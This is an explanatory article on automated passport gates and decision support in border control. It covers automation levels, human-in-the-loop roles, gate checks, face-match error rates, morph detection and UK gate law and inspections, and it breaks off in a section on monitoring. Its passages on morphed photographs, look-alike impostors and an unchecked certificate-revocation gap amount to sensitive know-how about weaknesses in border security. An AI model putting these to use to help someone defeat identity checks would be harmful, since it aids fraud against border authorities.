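# Autonomous decision systems and decision support systems in border control

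## What it means for a system to decide or to advise

Border authorities use computer systems to help check people who want to enter a country. Some systems decide a traveller's case by themselves. Others give an officer information, a score or a recommendation, and the officer decides. Many systems do some of both. The distinction affects who catches mistakes and who is responsible for them.

Suppose a traveller lands at the same airport twice. On her first trip she uses an automated passport gate (an eGate), which reads her passport, compares her face with the stored photograph and opens without any officer taking part. On her second trip the gates are out of service, so she queues for a desk, where an officer scans her passport, looks at a screen, asks how long she means to stay and lets her through. The desk may use the same passport chip and databases as the gate, and she reaches the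 same arrivals hall, but on the second trip she could not enter until an officer admitted her.

The gate is an autonomous decision system, which is a system whose output takes effect on a person without a human acting in that person's case. The screen is part of a decision support system, which gives information, a score or a recommendation to a human who makes the decision.

"Autonomous" has a weaker meaning here than in discussions of robots. The system need not learn, set its own goals or be intelligent in any sense. A barrier that ran on a dozen fixed rules would qualify, but a large neural network that ranked visa applications for an officer to decide would not. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) likewise counts simple software as well as AI as automated decision-making. It uses that phrase both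 for a gate that lets a traveller pass and for a flag on which an officer acts, so "automated" there covers both autonomous systems and decision support systems. People still influence an autonomous system, since they choose its rules and buy its cameras, but they do so before a given traveller arrives, and nobody acts on her case in particular.

### Where decision support comes from

The idea of decision support developed in business schools. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Scott Morton (1971) argued that fifteen years of company computing had done so little to improve how managers make decisions because companies had spent nearly all the effort on routine ones. Herbert Simon, who studied how people solve problems, had distinguished decisions for which someone has worked out a definite procedure from decisions too novel or too complex for one. Gorry and Scott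 Morton adopted this distinction and called the two kinds structured and unstructured.

Simon had also split deciding into three phases: noticing that something calls for a decision, working out the possible courses of action, and picking one. If rules cover all three, a computer can handle the whole decision. In Gorry and Scott Morton's example, a warehouse's stock falls below a set point, a formula gives the quantity to reorder, and the order goes out. If any phase can't be reduced to rules, the computer can still help, but a human has to supply the judgment.

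Gorry and Scott Morton's working paper of February 1971 called systems that help people decide "Management Decision Systems". The version published in *Sloan Management Review* the same year called them decision support systems. Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* treats that article as the first use of the term, while *A Critical Review of Decision Support Systems Foundational Articles* (Philips-Wren, Daly and colleagues, 2017) says more cautiously that it is perhaps the earliest. A rival account credits Peter Keen with the term in the late 1970s, which is too late if the article used it in 1971. According to Averweg's *Historical Overview of Decision Support Systems (DSS)*, Keen and Scott Morton's 1978 textbook reserves the term for cases where computer aids have value but the manager's judgment is essential.

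Gorry and Scott Morton also saw that the line between structured and unstructured decisions moves. Reordering stock had once been skilled work for a well-paid middle manager, but it was later done with a formula that, on standard items, did better on average than most people. Similarly, at the border, officers used to compare faces with passport photographs, and software now does this at gates. Judging whether a visitor really means to go home in three weeks looks much more like an unstructured decision.

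The distinction in the 1971 framework depends on whether anyone can write adequate rules for a decision, not on whether a human or a machine makes it. An authority may keep a human in charge of a decision that rules would handle well, out of caution or because the law requires it, or give a machine a decision that no known rule handles well. The framework therefore explains why support systems exist, but we can't use it to tell which kind of system a particular traveller has met.

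### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers approached the problem as one of control. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Its scale of ten levels of automation became the standard way to describe how much a human has handed over to a machine.

At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers every option at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and reports to the human afterwards, either always (7), on request (8), or only when its own program calls for it (9). At level 10 it acts without regard to the human. A desk whose screen recommends "admit" is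 at level 4, while a gate that opens and then shows the admission on a supervisor's monitor is at level 7.

A single number describes the automation of a passport check only crudely, because the check has several parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic, so a process can be almost wholly automatic at one stage and wholly manual at the next.

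A typical gate, as Yang and colleagues describe it, checks in turn whether the document is authentic, whether it belongs to the traveller, and whether she has a valid authorisation to cross. If the biometric comparison fails, an officer checks her identity manually. The traveller's possible encounters correspond to the four stages as follows.

| Stage | Gate opens | Gate sends her to an officer | Desk |
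|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The gate reads the chip, photographs her face and queries databases | The gate does the same; the officer may ask questions | A reader takes the chip data; the officer looks at her and asks questions |
| Analysing it | Software runs the three tests | Software runs the tests and one fails; the officer looks again | Software tests the document and shows any alert; the officer weighs her answers |
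| Choosing | Software applies a fixed rule and admits | Software applies a fixed rule and refers; the officer chooses whether to admit | The officer chooses |
| Acting | The barrier opens | The barrier stays shut; the officer admits or refuses her | The officer admits or refuses her |

The desk is also heavily automated in its first two stages. The officer there makes the choice, but she bases it on what the reader has collected and what the software displays. She may follow the display even when it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

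The gate also cannot refuse anyone. It can only admit a traveller or refer her case to an officer. This is one-sided automation, in which the machine may issue the favourable outcome on its own but only a human may issue the unfavourable one. It is easy to miss on a scale that runs from less automation to more, because the same gate sits high on that scale for admission and low for refusal.

### In the loop and on the loop

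Discussions of automation usually describe the human as "in the loop" or "on the loop." With a human in the loop, no outcome takes effect until that person acts. A human on the loop supervises and can step in, but the system acts by default.

People use both phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that "in the loop" can mean someone who labels training examples for a learning system, and can also mean a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose to drop the geometry and ask about causes. Take the human away. If the process can then produce no decision at all, that human was in the loop, and her contribution was constitutive: it was part of what made the decision. If the process produces its decisions anyway, but she could have stopped or changed one, she was on the loop and her role was corrective. (They call the first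 role a "gate" and the second a "switch", which is unlucky vocabulary for anyone writing about passport control.)

On this account, the most important step in the ten-level scale is from level 5, where the system acts "if the human approves", to level 6, where it acts "unless the human vetoes". Baum and Laux argue that this step changes the human's role in kind, although the scale presents it as one more increment. If the officer falls asleep, the queue stops at level 5 but keeps moving at level 6.

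Under the causal test, an official who must sign before an output takes effect is in the loop, however mechanically she signs. Having a human in the loop is therefore a much weaker assurance than it sounds, because someone who clicks "approve" on every file contributes no judgment. Baum and Laux think that a supervisor on the loop may protect people better if she is well prepared and really able to intervene. In either role, human involvement should be meaningful, which means review by a person with the authority, competence and information to change the outcome. The causal test can't show whether such review exists, and the law has its own tests for it.

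Supervision has a weakness too, because it is hard for people to stay alert when they hardly ever have to intervene. Long before eGates, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that gave operators very high responsibility and very little to do.

It also matters when a human can intervene. Someone who watches the system in real time can change the outcome for the traveller at the gate before it takes effect, while someone who reviews the logs afterwards or sets the machine's operating limits can only affect later travellers. Baum and Laux count all three as being on the loop. An authority that says humans oversee its gates could mean any of these roles.

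The gate fits neither definition if it is treated as a single process that ends in admission or refusal. The officer isn't necessary for every decision, since the gate admits people without her, but the process doesn't always reach a decision without her either, since a referred traveller has to wait for an officer. How one classifies the human depends on what one counts as the process. Baum and Laux make this distinction for a self-driving car, where the driver must confirm each lane change but the car picks its route unless he objects. If admission and refusal are likewise treated separately, the gate has an officer on the loop for admission, provided that someone is watching and can stop the barrier, and an officer in the loop for refusal.

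The same officer may well fill both positions in the same minute, supervising a row of gates while she deals with the people the gates have referred. Baum and Laux see this as a problem of job design, because a person who runs a process is badly placed to view it critically. They suggest that someone further from the front line should review the overall pattern of results.

### Systems that divide a decision into parts

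All of this assumes that one can identify a decision and who made it. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) objects that this often misses what happens in migration offices. Palmiotto worked from Derya Ozkul's January 2023 survey of the automated tools European states use on migrants and asylum seekers. Few of those tools replace a human. Most do part of the work, and an official makes the final decision. Such a tool would be classed as advising, which allows a government to say that the tool decided nothing, even though its part of the work may have determined much of the outcome.

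She keeps a category for solely automated decisions, in which no human takes part or human involvement is only token. In migration and asylum, she found only favourable decisions of this kind. For example, Norway's immigration directorate automatically grants some applications for family residence and citizenship and leaves the rest to caseworkers. She proposes three further categories for everything else, based on the purpose of the machine's output.

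Automated triage sorts cases and so determines the path each one takes. After Brexit, the United Kingdom had to process European citizens' residence applications, which numbered more than 7.2 million by the end of March 2023. Software allocated them to caseworkers, sending the more complex files to more senior staff. The European Commission has described this sort of allocation as low risk, reasoning that an official who receives the wrong file will pass it on. Palmiotto counters with an example from hospital triage, where the term comes from. A patient who urgently needs care but is tagged green instead of red can be seriously harmed, even though no doctor has made a decision about his treatment.

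In automated suspicion, the system's output flags a person for investigation. iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project, was meant to question travellers on camera before their journey and look for signs of lying in their faces, though no evidence shows that anyone can reliably detect lies this way. Travellers with high scores would then face more checks from border officers. An officer could still let them through, but an interrogation is a burden whatever the officer concludes.

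The remaining category, automated evidence, covers outputs that an official uses to prove a fact. Germany's asylum office uses software to estimate an applicant's dialect from a recording, for example as 60% Levantine Arabic and 20% Gulf Arabic, and puts the result in the applicant's file. In Canada, a tribunal revoked the refugee status of two sisters who had fled Somalia, after concluding that they were Kenyans who had entered under other names. Humans made the entire decision, but the main evidence against the sisters was a photo comparison by face recognition software. In 2022 the Federal Court found the tribunal's decision unreasonable and procedurally unfair.

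One tool can fall under several of these headings. The United Kingdom's system for detecting sham marriages generates suspicion when it flags couples for investigation. Its rating also stays available to the caseworker who later considers an application for permanent residence, so it can serve as evidence too.

The objection is a good one against labelling a whole system as one that "decides" or "advises". It is weaker against the causal test, because that test can be applied to each step separately. When software sends a file to a senior caseworker, the allocation is an outcome that no human acted to produce. Palmiotto doesn't class this as an automated decision, because she goes by the final decision, in which humans are plainly involved. If we apply the test to each step, the allocation is autonomous even though the final decision is not. Whether an autonomous step matters then depends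 on how it affects the person, and her categories are useful for judging that. A change of caseworker may not affect an applicant at all, whereas a flag that brings officials to the door has a large effect.

### Four questions for any border system

Palmiotto ends with her own guiding questions, which lead towards the fundamental rights at stake. The four questions below focus more on how a system works, and they apply to a gate, a visa office or a watchlist.

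1. What happens if no human acts? If the traveller gets in or the permit goes out, the system is autonomous for that outcome. If the case sits and waits, a human is in the loop. Waiting isn't harmless, though. A person whose application nobody opens has no refusal to complain about and no permission to travel either.

2. Which outcomes can the machine issue alone? The list should include referral, delay and extra scrutiny as well as admission and refusal. One-sided automation looks generous, since the machine can only say yes. It still divides people into those who get the quick yes and those who must face an officer, and an error in that division falls on the traveller.

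3. What does the human see? An officer may see the whole record, or a score with reasons, or only a coloured flag. Baum and Laux offer a useful test here: could she have formed the same judgment by independent means? A judge who reads a risk score alongside the case file could have. An officer with nothing but a red flag in front of her has no independent judgment to set against it, although formally the decision is hers.

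4. Whom can the person ask to reverse the result? At the desk she can at least argue with the officer in front of her. At a gate she first has to find one. If software flagged her weeks earlier, she may not know that there is anything to reverse, and the official who signed the decision may have no power over the rule that singled her out.

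## How an automated passport gate reaches its decision

A passport gate can admit people without an officer because it breaks the officer's work into more than a dozen small checks, each with a fixed rule for passing. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, describes most of them in detail in its *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015), which it wrote with experts from countries that were already running or testing gates. The guidelines are not binding and their accuracy figures are out of date, but the checks match those of the typical gate that Yang and colleagues described in 2024.

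### From the passport to the barrier

The traveller lays the photo page of her passport on a reader. A camera captures the machine-readable zone, the two lines of characters at the foot of the page that hold her name, nationality, date of birth and passport number. The gate uses these details to check whether she is eligible, since some authorities open their gates only to certain nationalities or only to adults. Frontex's *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015) puts this eligibility check before any test of the passport itself. If the camera can't read the two lines, she goes to an officer straight away.

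The gate then runs optical tests. Some digits in the two lines are checksums that software can recompute from the other characters, so a misread or carelessly altered character usually causes a mismatch. The lines must be completely visible under infrared light. The page must stay dull under ultraviolet light, because bright paper or traces of glue suggest tampering. A gate may also compare the page's security patterns with a library of genuine ones. If the authority doesn't keep that library up to date, its gates will start rejecting genuine passports with new designs.

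The chip provides stronger evidence than the printed page, and Frontex makes it the primary check. In the older of the two access protocols, the reader derives a key from the lines printed on the page, so it must scan the open page before it can read the chip. The reader then copies the holder's details and photograph from the chip. If the passport supports it, the gate also checks for a substituted chip by sending a challenge that only a chip with the right secret key can answer.

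The gate then must verify that the issuing state wrote this data and that nobody has changed it since. The chip carries a list of hashes, which are short numbers computed from each file that change if the file changes, and the issuing state signs this list digitally. The gate recomputes the hash of each file it has read, compares the results with the list, and checks the signature on the list. To confirm whose signature it is, the gate checks the certificate that identifies the signing key. The country's own certification authority signs that certificate, and the gate verifies it using a trusted copy of the authority's certificate.

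The other checks are worthless unless the signing key can be linked to a real state. According to Frontex, researchers who claim to have faked an official passport have often altered a file on the chip, written a new list of hashes and signed it with their own key. The data on such a chip is internally consistent, so only checking the key's link to a state reveals the forgery.

Two cross-checks guard against subtler fraud. The gate normally uses the passport's printed lines to query databases, so it compares them with the chip's data. Otherwise, someone who altered only the printed surname could make the gate look up a different person. The gate should also check that the country named on the chip matches the country whose certificate signed the data. Without this check, a forger who managed to sign with one country's key could claim another country's nationality and avoid a visa requirement.

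The gate examines the traveller's face only after the earlier steps. The camera must be able to capture people between 140 and 200 centimetres tall. Software finds the face in the frame, crops it, rotates it until the eyes are level and selects an image of adequate quality. The gate should also check that the face is live rather than a mask or a photograph, using special sensors, software or an operator who watches the video. Frontex recommended this check in 2015 but did not make it an absolute requirement. The gate then compares the live image with the photograph from the chip. If they don't match, it can try again with new images until a time limit runs out.

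The gate may also query databases, such as those listing stolen passports or alerts on wanted people. At the time of the guidelines, EU rules allowed systematic queries on the passports of people with free-movement rights, but not on the people themselves. A possible hit sends the traveller to an officer. The steps may not run in exactly the order described here, since Frontex advises starting each one as soon as its data is available. It allowed two seconds for photographing the page, eight for reading a typical chip and one for comparing the faces.

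### Why one failure is enough

The barrier opens only if the traveller passes every required test, so a perfect face match can't make up for a bad signature. An officer at a desk, by contrast, may weigh a worn passport against a convincing traveller. Under Frontex's operational guidelines, anyone who fails a test either goes to the manual desk or waits while the gate's operator or a colleague sorts out the problem.

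For honest travellers, small chances of failure therefore add up. If a genuine traveller fails the separate tests with probabilities f₁, f₂ and so on, and the failures are independent, her chance of referral is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃)…

If the document tests wrongly fail 1% of genuine travellers, the face comparison 2% and the database query 0.5%, the gate refers about 3.5% of them to an officer, which is more than any single test fails.

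The type of fraud determines which tests can detect it. A traveller who uses someone else's genuine passport passes every test of the document. The database query may reveal the fraud if the owner has reported the passport missing, but otherwise the gate relies on the face comparison to detect it.

The gate also needs rules for tests it can't complete. If the certificate it needs to check the signature is missing, Frontex counts that as a failure, so honest travellers can be delayed and sent to the desk because of how their governments distribute certificates. But if the gate can't find out whether the issuing state has revoked a certificate, Frontex says this should not count as a failure, because so few states made that information easy to get. This second rule gives forgers a small opportunity.

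One optional test is too unreliable to be a condition for opening the gate. A gate can compare the photograph on the chip with the one printed on the page to help detect passports whose printed photograph has been replaced. However, the security features printed over the photograph interfere with the comparison, which may wrongly fail about 10% of genuine passports. Frontex suggests that a mismatch could prompt an official to take a closer look, which would make the test decision support within an otherwise autonomous system.

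### Scores and thresholds

The software gives each pair of face images a similarity score, and the gate accepts the pair if the score reaches a threshold. A threshold is needed because faces are alike only to a degree, whereas a digital signature is either valid or invalid.

Suppose similarity scores run from 0 to 100. Two photographs of the same woman usually score above 80, but a pair taken nine years apart, one of them in bad light, may score only 55. Photographs of two different people usually score below 30, but an occasional pair reaches 60. No threshold separates the two groups perfectly. With a threshold of 50, the gate correctly accepts the woman despite the bad light but also wrongly accepts the occasional pair of strangers. With a threshold of 65, it rejects both.

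Each threshold therefore has two error rates:

- The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold.
- The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that score below it.

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, though either rate may stay the same. Better software or photographs move the two groups of scores further apart, which can improve both rates. If the software and cameras stay the same, however, an authority can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. This is why Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that a single percentage can't express an algorithm's accuracy.

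Frontex's operational guidelines aim to make travel as easy as possible while meeting a security requirement. Its technical guidelines follow the same logic, first setting the false match rate at 0.1% or less and then recommending that the false non-match rate should be no higher than 5% at that setting. (Frontex calls these the false accept and false reject rates.) An authority that met both limits exactly would let one random impostor in a thousand past the face comparison and refer one genuine traveller in twenty. Repeated attempts can change both rates, because a second image helps a genuine traveller who blinked but also gives an impostor another chance.

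Frontex advises authorities not to rely on the supplier's figures and describes a way to check the false match rate while a gate is in use. The gate briefly keeps the passport photographs of the last ten travellers, without their names, and compares each new live face with all ten. The photographs are of other people, so none should match, and the share of comparisons that do is an estimate of the false match rate. Frontex recommends at least 30,000 comparisons, which takes about 3,000 travellers. If the true rate were 0.1%, about 30 of the 30,000 would be false matches.

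### A hundred thousand travellers

Rates this small are easier to judge as numbers of people. In this example, 100,000 travellers use a bank of gates, and 10 of them are impostors with other people's passports. The example covers only the face comparison, with a false match rate of 0.1% and a false non-match rate of 2%.

| | Number | Passes the face comparison | Goes to an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
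| Genuine travellers | 99,990 | about 97,990 | about 2,000 |
| Impostors | 10 | 0.01 expected | 9.99 expected |

An expected value of 0.01 means that one impostor would get through for every hundred groups of this size, or about one in ten million travellers. To achieve this, the gate refers 2,000 genuine travellers in each group to an officer. The officer sees about 200 genuine travellers for each impostor, so she has good reason to suspect the camera first when a match fails.

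The figure of 0.01 is much too optimistic, because the false match rate normally assumes what Frontex calls passive impostors, people who make no effort to resemble the passport's owner. The ten-photograph check has the same limitation, since it might compare a man of 25 with the woman of 70 ahead of him in the queue. A real impostor would look for a passport whose owner resembles him, and might also change his hair or put on glasses.

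If ten impostors each used the passport of someone they resembled, and one in ten passed, the expected number of successful impostors would be 1, instead of the 0.01 implied by the gate's official false match rate of 0.1%. One in ten is only an illustration, and the true rate depends on how good a likeness an impostor can find. Twins are the extreme case, and NIST (2022) tested separately whether algorithms can tell them apart. Because a gate's false match rate measures how the software treats strangers, it is a poor forecast of how many determined impostors will get in.

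### What NIST's tests find now

NIST continually tests one-to-one face comparison algorithms that developers submit. According to ROC (2025), an American vendor that takes part, the test's "visa-border" category compares visa application photographs with live border captures, and its "border-border" category compares live captures with earlier border images. A passport gate more closely resembles the visa-border category, because one of the gate's two images is a formal portrait.

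In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* counted more than 350 algorithms in the test. The one that ranked 112th on border-border images had a false non-match rate of 1.08% at a false match rate of one in a million. That is about a fifth of the false non-match rate Frontex would have tolerated in 2015, at a false match rate a thousand times lower. Of the 100,000 travellers above, this algorithm would refer about 1,080 genuine people instead of 2,000.

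The leading algorithms do better still. Neurotechnology, another vendor, reports from NIST's tables that at a false match rate of one in 100,000, the best false non-match rate on police mugshots is 0.20% and the median developer's is 0.44%. Mugshots are posed, so these rates are less informative about performance at a gate.

These figures don't measure the referral rate of a working gate. NIST gives each algorithm a fixed set of photographs, whereas a gate has to photograph travellers who may be tired, rushed or looking at the wrong screen. False reject rates also normally leave out cases where the system never gets a usable image. But a gate can try again when the first picture is bad. An authority can find out how often its gates wrongly refer people only by measuring it at the gates.

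#### Differences between groups

An overall rate can also hide large differences between groups of people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains why the two kinds of error have different causes.

False non-matches depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting can leave a dark-skinned person underexposed, and too much light can wash out a fair-skinned one. A camera not adjusted for very tall or very short people captures their faces at an angle. An authority can reduce these errors with better lamps and cameras. Otherwise, the gates will keep sending these travellers to the desk.

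False match rates vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent. An algorithm may give higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another, for instance because its developer trained it on too few faces from the first group. The same threshold then produces more false matches in the first group. To measure this, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. It then compares different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, and reports how many times higher the rate is in the worst group than in the best.

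At a gate, a high false match rate in one group makes that group's passports more useful to thieves, but doesn't inconvenience its honest travellers, who only need to match their own passports. An impostor of the same sex, age and origin as the passport holder has a better chance of passing, so NIST's comparisons within groups resemble real impostor attempts somewhat more closely than comparisons between strangers of every kind do, although a thief can still pick the best likeness within a group.

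### Morphed photographs

A morph is a single photograph that blends two or more people's faces. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) drew attention to the danger morphs pose for passports. A person with a clean record could apply for a passport using a photograph that blends her face with an accomplice's. If the passport office accepts the photograph, the state stores it on the passport's chip and digitally signs it. Both people may then be able to use the passport.

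A passport photograph that blends the faces of the applicant and an accomplice defeats almost all the gate's checks at once. The paper, ink, chip and signature are genuine. The signature shows that the issuing state put this photograph on the chip, but it can't show that the photograph depicts only one person. The gate looks up the applicant's name, and the databases hold nothing against her. When her accomplice uses the gate, his live face may well be similar enough to the blended photograph to reach the match threshold.

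More accurate face comparison has not solved the problem of morphs. In May 2026 Mei Ngan of NIST presented results for five leading developers, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Over seven years, the false non-match rates of the developers' algorithms had fallen markedly, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all. One likely reason is that a good algorithm must tolerate ageing, a beard or bad light, and the same tolerance can lead it to accept a morph that is partly the right face.

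Developers have therefore built separate morph detectors. Single-image detectors examine one photograph for signs of blending, which suits a passport office that has only the photograph submitted with the application. Two-image detectors also use a second picture known to be genuine, such as the live capture at a gate. Each kind has its own two error rates, which are the share of morphs it misses and the share of genuine photographs it wrongly flags.

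Morph detection was barely usable six years ago. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when set to flag one genuine photograph in 100. The notable exception was a University of Bologna detector that missed only 5% of the morphs in one collection, but the university had also developed the method used to make them. CADE's *NIST issues guidelines to detect fake face photos and prevent identity fraud* reports that single-image detection can now be very accurate when the type of morphing software is familiar to the system, but that accuracy drops sharply when it isn't. The detectors tested in 2020 also had trouble with photographs that had been printed and scanned, which matters because many countries accept passport applications by post.

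Two-image detection has improved. In Ngan's 2026 example, a leading detector catches about 72% of morphs while flagging 1 in 100 genuine photographs. If all 10 impostors in the earlier example used morphs, the detector would catch about 7 of them and flag about 1,000 honest travellers. At these error rates, an authority would hesitate to let the detector close the barrier. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. This would not delay anyone at the gate, but a morph user would already be in the country before the investigation began. The summary table in NIST's *FATE MORPH*, the continuing evaluation of these detectors, uses a stricter setting of 3 false flags per 1,000 genuine photographs, which would mean about 300 honest travellers flagged in the same example.

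The passport office is a better place to stop the fraud. Ngan and Grother (2025) say in *Considerations for Implementing Morph Detection in Operations* that trusted photo capture reduces the threat significantly. This could mean that an official takes the picture instead of accepting one from the applicant. An office can also search its existing records with the new photograph, since a morph may produce high scores for two different people. NIST reported in 2022 that the best such systems caught 92% of morphs at one false flag per 100 searches when the records held one genuine photograph of each of the two people. They caught 77% when only the applicant was on file.

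### Searching among many faces

The gate described so far compares one live face with the photo in one passport. This is called face verification, and it tests whether the traveller is the person the passport identifies. A gate that works without passports has to search a stored collection of faces for the traveller's, and a gate that checks travellers against a watchlist has to do a similar search. This is called face identification, and it gives the software many more chances to be wrong.

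Take a traveller who isn't in the collection at all. Each comparison with a stored face avoids a false match with probability 1 − FMR, where FMR is the false match rate. If the N comparisons are independent, all of them avoid one with probability (1 − FMR)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

If the false match rate is one in a million per comparison and the system searches 50,000 stored faces, a traveller whose face is not stored has about a 4.9% chance of at least one false match. That is roughly one in twenty such travellers.

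| Stored faces | False match rate of 1 in 1,000,000 | False match rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | more than 99.9% |

To bring the chance of a false match down to 0.1% with 50,000 stored faces, an authority would need a false match rate of about one in 50 million per comparison. It could raise the threshold, but the system would then miss more of the people who are in the collection. It could also shrink the collection, for instance to the passengers it expects that day.

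A false match against a collection of people who may enter can open the barrier for someone who shouldn't pass, while a false match against a watchlist sends an innocent traveller to an officer. Almost nobody is on the watchlist, so nearly everyone in the queue could be falsely matched to it. If each comparison had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a watchlist of 50,000 faces would produce false alerts for about 4,900 of every 100,000 travellers.

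A watchlist search also reverses the consequences of the two errors. A missed match delays an honest traveller in verification, but in a watchlist search it lets a wanted person through, because the gate treats the absence of a match as a pass. NIST measures this error as the false negative identification rate, which is the share of searches for people in the collection that fail to return them at or above the threshold.

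The formula is an approximation. It describes algorithms that search by making N separate comparisons and then sorting the results. NIST warns that other algorithms work differently, so a buyer has to test their searches directly. Differences between groups also grow when both the collection and the travellers include many people from an affected group. If the false match rate within one group were ten times higher, at one in 100,000, and all 50,000 stored faces belonged to that group, a traveller from that group who wasn't in the collection would have a 39% chance of a false match instead of 4.9%.

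## The United Kingdom's passport gates and the officers who watch them

Most foreign nationals need permission to enter the United Kingdom, known as leave to enter. *The Immigration (Leave to Enter and Remain) Order 2000* allows certain visitors to obtain it "by passing through an automated gate". No immigration officer has to confirm the leave afterwards, so for these visitors the gate is an autonomous decision system in law as well as in practice.

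Officers from Border Force, the part of the Home Office (the interior ministry) that runs passport control, still work at the gates. The government relies on them to catch what the gates miss. Three official inspections between 2020 and 2026 show in some detail how well they can do this.

### What the gate grants

Under article 8B of the Order, a traveller can get leave to enter at the gate if she is a national of a listed country, holds a passport from a listed country, is old enough and is coming as a visitor. The leave lasts six months, on condition that she does not take a job or claim public funds.

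*An inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2022), a report by the then Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, explains that the opening of the barrier has different legal effects for different travellers. British and Irish citizens need no leave (permission to enter or stay), so the gate only confirms their nationality. A Polish woman with settled status, the residence right for EU citizens who had made their home in the country before Brexit, already has leave. Her cousin, who is visiting for a week, receives leave when the barrier opens.

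Under an older route, in Article 8A of the 2000 Order, an immigration officer authorises a particular person to use the gates for up to 24 months. The officer can withdraw the authorisation at any time without telling the traveller. No officer considers each trip, and her reasons for travelling may have changed since she was authorised. According to the explanatory note to the 2010 amendment that created this route, the traveller receives no notice of her leave to enter. If anyone later questions it, she has to show how and when she entered.

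The gates opened in 2008 for British and other European adults. Children aged 12 to 17 gained access in 2017 if they travelled with an adult. In 2019 the government added visitors from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It lowered the minimum age to ten in 2023 and to eight in July 2026. Children under eight, and anyone under 18 travelling alone, still have to see an officer.

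The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Immigration (Leave to Enter and Remain) (Amendment) Order* (2026) estimates that the latest change will make about 1.5 million more children eligible within a year. The Home Office expects only modest benefits, mostly shorter queues in the school holidays. It accepts that officers will have less contact with these children and the adults who bring them, which makes it harder to notice a child at risk. It considers this risk small and relies on the officers in the arrivals hall and at the monitors to reduce it further.

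### Admitted on the wrong terms

A gate can check a traveller's identity but not her reason for coming. When the seven nationalities gained access in 2019, this caused trouble for travellers who needed a different kind of leave, mainly students on short courses and performers with brief engagements. They were supposed to go to a desk for a stamp. If they used a gate instead, they entered lawfully as visitors but couldn't lawfully do what they had come for, even if every check the gate made was correct.

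Neal found that the Home Office had foreseen this. In an internal document from March 2019, it noted that the gates couldn't identify these travellers, and in another it estimated that up to 85,000 students might bypass the desks by mistake. It relied on letters from colleges and on arrivals hall signs, which officers said were all in English.

The remedy depended on how far the traveller had gone. If she was still in the arrivals hall, an officer could change her leave and stamp her passport. In an internal check, 61% of the officers asked knew to stamp a student's passport, but only 16% knew that they also had to change the student's leave. One officer told inspectors about refusing such requests because people used the gates to avoid the queue and then came back for a stamp.

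A performer who had been given the wrong leave and had already passed customs could get a correction letter through her sponsor. A student on a course of more than 30 days had to leave the country and re-enter through a staffed desk, and a trip to Ireland didn't count. By July 2019, the Home Office had required around 100 students to do this, while Border Force had issued only four letters excusing exceptional cases. The Home Office solved the students' problem in December 2020 by changing the rules so that students who come for up to six months count as visitors, which makes the leave granted at the gate correct for them.

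Neal also had trouble finding out who was accountable for the gates' performance. The Home Office did not give him complete contracts with Vision-Box, the Portuguese company that supplied the gates, or the targets it used to judge the company. It also couldn't extract complaints about the gates from its complaints system. In its published reply, it said there were few complaints and promised a new system during 2022.

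### Who has to act

Border Force's procedures describe three jobs. The roving officer watches the queue and can stop people before they reach a gate. The monitoring officer watches camera images of up to ten gates on a screen and can reject a traveller or close a gate. The referrals officer sits at a desk and deals with the people the gates have not accepted.

The gates won't run unless an authorised officer has logged in to the monitoring terminal, but that officer doesn't have to do anything for a particular adult to enter. At sites with five gates or fewer, which have no roving officer, a message appears on the monitoring officer's screen when a child uses a gate, and the gate stays shut until the officer presses "yes".

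Refusals need the most human involvement. John Tuckett, the current chief inspector, examined 100 refusals from the first half of 2025 in *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK* (2026). In all 100, a manager of the right rank had authorised the officer's decision.

| Outcome | Who must act in the traveller's case |
|---|---|
| The gate admits an adult | Nobody |
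| The gate admits a child at a small site | The monitoring officer, by pressing "yes" |
| The gate refers a traveller | Nobody |
| A referred traveller enters | The referrals officer |
| Border Force refuses a traveller | An officer and a manager |

An officer is therefore in the loop for children at small sites and, if she is paying attention, on the loop for adults. But this may not protect the children much. The monitoring officer is supposed to check that each child has a responsible adult, by watching the queue or comparing surnames, while also watching four other gates. Some officers couldn't see the gates directly, and some had no way to talk to the staff at the gates. Neal thought any safeguarding they did was likely to be "perfunctory at best". None of the officers at Glasgow mentioned safeguarding when his inspectors asked about their main duties.

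### Watching the screen

Border Force recommends that an officer monitor the gates for no more than 30 minutes without a break, and sets an upper limit of one hour. Frontex also recommends 30 minutes.

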